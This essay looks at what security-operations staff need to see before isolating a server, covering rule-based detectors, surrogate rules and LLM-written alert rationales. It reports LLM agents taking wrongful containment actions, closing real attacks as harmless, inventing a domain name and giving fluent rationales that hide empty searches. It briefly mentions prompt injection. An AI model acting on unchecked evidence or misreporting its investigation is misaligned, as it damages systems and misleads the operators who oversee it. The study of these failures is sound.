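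A list of failed conditions is also one-sided, because it contains only the surrogate's reasons for the alert. But an operator can use it to dismiss the alert as well as to accept it, as the month-end example shows. Adding the conditions the event satisfied and the features the rules don't cover might have drawn attention to the new destination. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test rules or security alerts.

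## What should an operator see before an action that is hard to undo?

Suppose it is 02:20 on the last night of the month. The billing server has just made 34 failed login attempts on the file server, and the operator must decide whether to isolate the billing server from the network. The operator can easily reconnect it later, but can't easily make up for sending a night's invoices late. If an intruder is on the server, every minute of delay gives them more time to reach other machines.

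Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about language models. One analyst was relaxed about automatic responses that lock accounts, because an administrator can undo a wrongful lock the next day, but a manager worried about a model "isolating a critical server". Most participants wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. That is sensible when the model only raises an alert, but not when it isolates machines itself, because a false positive then does damage before anyone checks.

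*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated two arrangements on 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could act on any verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model closed some real attacks as harmless. The model took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 left 14 actions a day, of which 1.3, or about 9%, were wrong. If the model's confidence were calibrated, at most 5% would be wrong.

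*OpenSec* (2026) tested four models on simulated incidents that included misleading evidence. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against the wrong targets. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of its 40 incidents. It had looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its actions. An operator who must approve such an action needs that evidence on the screen, and how much of it they can check depends on the kind of explanation the detector provides.

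### Rules that are themselves the detector

Rudin's advice was to build readable models from the start, so that an explanation cannot differ from the model. Fu and colleagues followed it in IDSForge, the detector they published in October 2026. Its neural network, an autoencoder, learns a range for each relevant feature of a harmless connection instead of producing an anomaly score. In the paper's example, a web connection with a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 packets sent produces this rule:

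```
IF    430 ≤ mean packet length ≤ 610
AND   9 ≤ packets sent ≤ 22
THEN  harmless
```

The ranges must be wide enough to cover similar connections that the network has not met, but not so wide that they cover attacks. Two of the five quantities that training minimises pull in these opposite directions:

```
too narrow:   − Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)
too empty:    volume of the box / harmless connections inside it
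```

The first quantity rises as the ranges shrink, and the second rises when a box contains a lot of unused space. With features scaled from 0 to 1, a box measuring 0.2 by 0.3 has a volume of 0.06. If it holds 30 connections, the second quantity is 0.06 / 30 = 0.002. Doubling both sides might bring in three more connections, but it would raise the quantity to 0.007, so training discourages the larger box.

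A compiler then merges overlapping boxes without changing the total region they cover, and writes the result as Suricata rules. Each server has its own set of rules for connections made to it. A connection that matches any of these rules passes, and a default rule raises an alert for any other connection. When there is an alert, the software finds the rule nearest to the connection and lists the limits that the connection broke.

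The operator can check these limits against the recorded traffic, as with a signature, and can be sure that the detector used them. With extracted rules, the operator cannot be sure that they match what the detector did. Fu and colleagues used several methods to explain an ordinary autoencoder, giving the methods only harmless traffic to learn from. The rules from *Dissect Black Box*, the best of these methods, disagreed with the autoencoder on 5.25% to 7.17% of connections, and the paper's headline figure of "up to 7.17%" refers to this result. Trustee, the tree-based method, disagreed on 40% to 53%.

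IDSForge's F1 scores of at least 98.79% came from test sets with equal numbers of harmless and malicious connections. On CIC-IDS2017, the rules caught 99.64% of attacks and accepted 99.66% of harmless traffic. If 100 in a million connections were malicious, the same rates would produce about 100 real alerts and 3,400 false ones. Fewer than 3% of alerts would be real, and the F1 score would fall from 99.65% to about 5.5%. A broken rule from this detector would be a good reason to investigate the billing server, but not to isolate it.

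The paper also contains a rare direct comparison of rules with a score. When the researchers replaced the rules with a single threshold on the same network's reconstruction error, the share of attacks caught fell by almost 22 percentage points. Using readable rules evidently didn't make this detector less accurate. But the rules were specific to each server, while the threshold was the same for all of them, so tailoring may explain some of the rules' advantage.

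An operator could still miss an intruder, because connections that fall inside any one of the ranges the rules accept raise no alert and so come with no explanation. Each of the 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017 is readable, but checking them all at 30 seconds each would take 132 hours. Reviewing one server's rules would be quicker, but it is hard to work out what hundreds of overlapping ranges accept together.

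The reasons may also be accurate but unhelpful. IDSForge describes each connection with eight features covering timing, size and the pattern of connections, but not whether a login failed. The alert for the billing server might list "packets sent: 31, limit 22", and the operator would still have to find the failed logins. The nearest rule might even describe a different activity, such as a backup, and the broken limits would then show how the logins differ from a backup.

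Fu and colleagues prove that any connection the detector accepts before an update is still accepted afterwards, so updates can't cause new false alarms on normal traffic it already accepted. But if an operator mistakenly reports an intruder's connection as a false alarm, and the update accepts it, no later update will make the detector reject it. Someone would have to find the rule and remove it by hand. In a test with five days of traffic, the average volume of the rules grew from 0.12 to 0.68 on a normalised scale. Detection improved over the same period, but five days is too short to show whether the growth would eventually let attacks through.

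No operators took part in the evaluation. Fu and colleagues ran the detector on datasets and replayed recorded traffic through Suricata, leaving tests on large-scale production traffic for future work. They say operators can audit, edit or remove single rules. The software allows this, but it is unknown whether operators would do it correctly in the middle of the night.

### An extracted rule beside a calibrated score

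A SOC that already has a good anomaly detector may prefer to keep it. Beside each alert, the SOC could show which conditions the event failed in a set of extracted rules, and a probability estimated from how past alerts with similar scores turned out. The operator can check the conditions in the logs and see how many past alerts the probability is based on.

The model and the rules will sometimes disagree. The earlier network has a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and the model raises 1,099 alerts and catches 99 attacks. Suppose its surrogate raises 999 of the same alerts and 5,000 that the model does not. The attack counts in each row below are invented.

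| Model | Extracted rules | Flows | Attacks | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Alert | 999 | 80 | 8% |
| Alert | No alert | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| No alert | Alert | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% |
| No alert | No alert | 993,901 | 0 | 0% |

A probability calibrated on all the model's alerts would be 9%. This is correct on average but too high for alerts with a matching rule and much too low for those without one. The SOC should therefore keep separate records for the two groups.

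When the model and the surrogate both raise an alert, their agreement is weak corroboration, because the developers built the surrogate to imitate the model. A signature written independently of the model would be better evidence. The operator should check the failed conditions first.

The checks need to produce strong evidence. With the costs used earlier, isolating the billing server at the end of the month is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 50%. To raise that chance from 8% to 50%, the operator needs evidence that is about 11.5 times as common in attacks as in false alarms. A successful login after the 34 failures, followed by the copying of files the billing program never uses, might be strong enough. Finding that all 34 attempts used one account would not raise the chance that far.

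**Only the model raises an alert.** This combination is the most likely to mislead, because the screen could show a high score beside "matches rule 7: nightly billing, normal". The match shows only that the surrogate failed to reproduce whatever led to the alert, but an operator could easily take it to mean that the server is safe. The software should hide the matching rule and show that no explanation is available.

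The operator should then not close the alert or isolate the server based on the score alone. It is useful to search for evidence the rules leave out, such as a connection to an outside address that the server has never contacted before. If these searches don't settle whether the alert is a real attack, it should go to tier 2. In the invented example, evidence only about four times as common in attacks as in false alarms would justify isolation. In another SOC, most alerts of this kind might be false, and the team can find out only by recording outcomes. At 100 alerts a day, the team would have 3,000 cases in a month.

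**Only the rules raise an alert.** If the SOC uses the rules only for explanation, operators should never see these cases, because there is no alert to explain. If it also runs the rules in a firewall, they act as a second detector, which in this example is right once in 5,000 alerts. Nobody should isolate a server on that basis. The people who maintain the model should examine a sample of these alerts to see where the rules copy the model inaccurately. The sample might occasionally include an attack that the model missed.

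**Neither raises an alert.** The operator usually sees nothing, but someone investigating a different alert might look up the billing server and find a low score and a rule that agrees with it. The rule adds no independent reassurance, because the surrogate also copies the model's mistakes. Signatures and occasional checks of randomly chosen events don't have this weakness.

This advice is based on how surrogates work and on arithmetic, not on a trial. Rajhans's comparison of explanation styles is the closest to such a trial, but it didn't include extracted rules, so it can't show what operators do when a rule and a score conflict. A trial could show operators the same alert with a rule that agrees with the score, a rule that conflicts with it, or no rule, and count how often they close an alert about a real attack.

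### A rationale written by a language model

Many SOCs now get explanations in ordinary prose. For the billing server, a language model might write:

> All 34 attempts used the billing account. The pattern is consistent with an expired password. No suspicious activity was found on other hosts. The recommended action is to close the alert.

This is much easier to read than a list of packet sizes. It also covers what many operators said they wanted, including the likely cause and the next step.

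Vendors' estimates of how common such tools are vary widely. A survey for Prophet Security, reported in IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026), found that 40% of organisations used AI in their daily SOC work. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, cites a Dropzone AI figure of 39% in full production. Strike48's survey found that 74% had deployed agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. The companies asked different people different questions, and each has a commercial interest in the answer. In Strike48's survey, only 30% of teams said they let agents act with high or full autonomy.

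Vendors' figures on quality need similar care. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that Stellar Cyber's software and human analysts reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time in customer trials. That figure would include any cases in which both dismissed a real attack.

Independent field studies give a better idea of what operators do with these tools. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to make sense of data and gather context. They asked for a direct answer, such as "is this malicious?", in only 4% of requests, according to one of the researchers, quoted by SecurityBrief UK. But these analysts chose what to ask, whereas an agent that attaches a verdict to every alert does so whether or not anyone wants it.

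Banstola and colleagues studied an agent of that kind. On 34 of the 108 tickets, the analysts deleted the agent's proposed action and filed the report with no action. They kept nearly as much of the agent's other text on these tickets as on the rest. They never added a stronger action than the agent had suggested. So they were willing to use its research without following its recommendations, at least when it proposed a stronger action than they wanted.

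Less reassuringly, the analysts removed the agent's stated uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them. They may have had good reasons, since they knew the network better. But a colleague who later reads "benign" in the ticket can't tell that the agent had reported uncertainty. Analysts also rarely questioned the agent. They sent it a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, and on most of the others they waited for the report and then used it or didn't.

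The agent could do little harm by itself, because the researchers gave it only tools that read data. A bad run wasted an investigation but could not disconnect a server. For actions that are hard to undo, this limit protects the SOC more reliably than a good explanation does, because it works even when nobody reads the explanation.

The most favourable result comes from a randomised trial, though a vendor ran it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that users had reported as suspicious. Verdicts from analysts with the agent were 77% more accurate than a control group's, and the agent's explanations helped them work more efficiently. They did not tend to accept its "malicious" verdicts without checking. That is encouraging for isolation, which would normally follow such a verdict. However, a reported email contains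 much of the evidence needed to judge it, whereas the evidence about the billing server is scattered across several machines.

Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of using language models in a SOC. A few admitted that they didn't always check the output. One manager said that because the tool works, people skip a review to make things easier, and then they skip the next one. The participants had all used language models, and the interviewers had put over-reliance on the list of risks to discuss, so the ranking reflects what these people feared, not how often over-reliance occurs.

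### Do the stated reasons match what produced the answer?

The statements in a rationale may be false, as when Banstola and colleagues' agent invented a domain name, or they may be true but have little to do with the verdict. A language model produces its explanation the same way as its other text, by generating likely words, so the explanation is not a record of the calculation behind the verdict.

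As with a surrogate, a developer can test the connection between the rationale and the recommendation by changing the evidence. If the rationale is that an expired password caused the failed logins, the developer can delete the record of the expiry and rerun the model several times, since its answers vary. If the model still recommends closing the alert, the expired password was not the deciding reason. A SOC could run this test regularly on closed alerts.

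Tsegai and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the wording of a rationale can hide the real basis for a verdict. Their agents had to justify each verdict, and the researchers recorded every search. One common design dismissed 98.6% of real attacks when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 missed attacks followed an investigation that found no records.

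An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine. "No suspicious activity was found" is true in both cases. An operator who reads it can't tell whether the agent examined 40,000 records or none.

Asking the model to review its own work didn't help. In the design that included this step, the review changed 95 verdicts, 79 of them from correct to wrong. In 74 cases the model had retrieved nothing new, so it reached the opposite conclusion from the same records. A fluent argument for either conclusion would give the operator very little evidence that it was correct.

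The paper's design passed the proposed verdict and the evidence to two separate agents, one to challenge the verdict and one to judge it. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no correct ones. An operator may therefore learn more from a separate challenge than from a longer explanation by the same model. The tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the attacks were mostly web server scans, so results may differ with newer models and other attacks.

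*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that stronger models sorted true alerts from false ones well, while the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, was right on only 18 of 35 alerts in one test. According to Tsegai and colleagues, that benchmark gave each model the relevant recording, whereas their own agents had to search for evidence. This suggests that part of the problem lies in the search, which a polished summary leaves out.

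### Why links can be checked and prose cannot

Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than solving the problem alone, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in reviewing the research. The three factual statements in the billing rationale differ a great deal in this respect:

| Statement | What the operator needs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 attempts used the billing account | A link to the 34 records | Who was using the account |
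| Consistent with an expired password | A link to the expiry record | Whether the expiry caused the failures |
| No suspicious activity on other hosts | The search itself, with its hosts, times and number of records examined | Anything outside the search |

Like the screenshots in the university SOC, a link shows the operator a record fetched by ordinary software, so the model cannot alter it. If the link is broken or shows a different account, the operator sees the error in seconds. Without a link, the operator has no such sign of an error, because the model's false statements read as smoothly as its true ones.

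Links to source records have limits too. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study warned that a model's source citations aren't always reliable, and an engineer observed that its reasoning can be sound even when its answer is wrong. The model also selects which records to link, so it could cite the expired password and leave out a new outside connection, even if every link worked. Attackers can also influence some of the text in logs, such as the user names they try. Participants warned of a related danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model in the data it reads.

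Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, drew up a checklist for good reports from 13 guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Under the checklist, a report should state its assumptions, give evidence that a third party can follow, and reach a clear and persuasive conclusion. That suits a report on a finished investigation, but before an operator isolates a system, a persuasive conclusion may discourage them from checking the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. A SOC could therefore show the operator the evidence first, and the model's recommendation only after they have entered a provisional decision.

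### A screen for the billing server

For the decision at 02:20, such a screen might look like this, with each item in square brackets linking to records or a search:

```
ISOLATE 10.20.4.17 (BILLING SERVER)?

Trigger         34 failed logins in 47 s; limit 20      [34 records]
For an attack   New outside address contacted at 02:11  [1 record]
Against         Account password expired at 00:00       [1 record]
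                Same alert after last 4 changes         [4 tickets]
Not checked     Programs running on the server: no access
Past outcomes   80 of 999 similar alerts were attacks   [list]
If isolated     Month-end invoices stop; owner on call
Smaller step    Block the new outside address only
```

The past outcomes give a starting probability of 8%, before the operator considers the new address. A language model could assemble the rest if software fetches the records. The line for what nobody has checked matters because the operator could otherwise mistake an empty space on the screen for a clean result.

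The operator needs the line about isolation as much as the information about the attack. Rules, scores and rationales about network traffic don't show what the billing server is doing for the business tonight, so the SOC has to get that from the server's owner in advance. The SOC could also require a second person to approve the isolation. Similarly, one of the analysts in Thurner and colleagues' study said that at least two people must approve a response plan before its release.

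Blocking the outside address first may let the operator postpone the harder decision of whether to isolate the server. Suppose we rate the harm of a missed attack at 50, of wrongly isolating this server also at 50, and of wrongly blocking one outside address at 2. If the block prevented all the harm from an attack, it would be worthwhile when the chance of an attack was above about 4%. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be about 7%, still below the 8% starting estimate. The operator can block the address immediately, check which program made the connection, and call the owner before deciding whether to stop the invoices.
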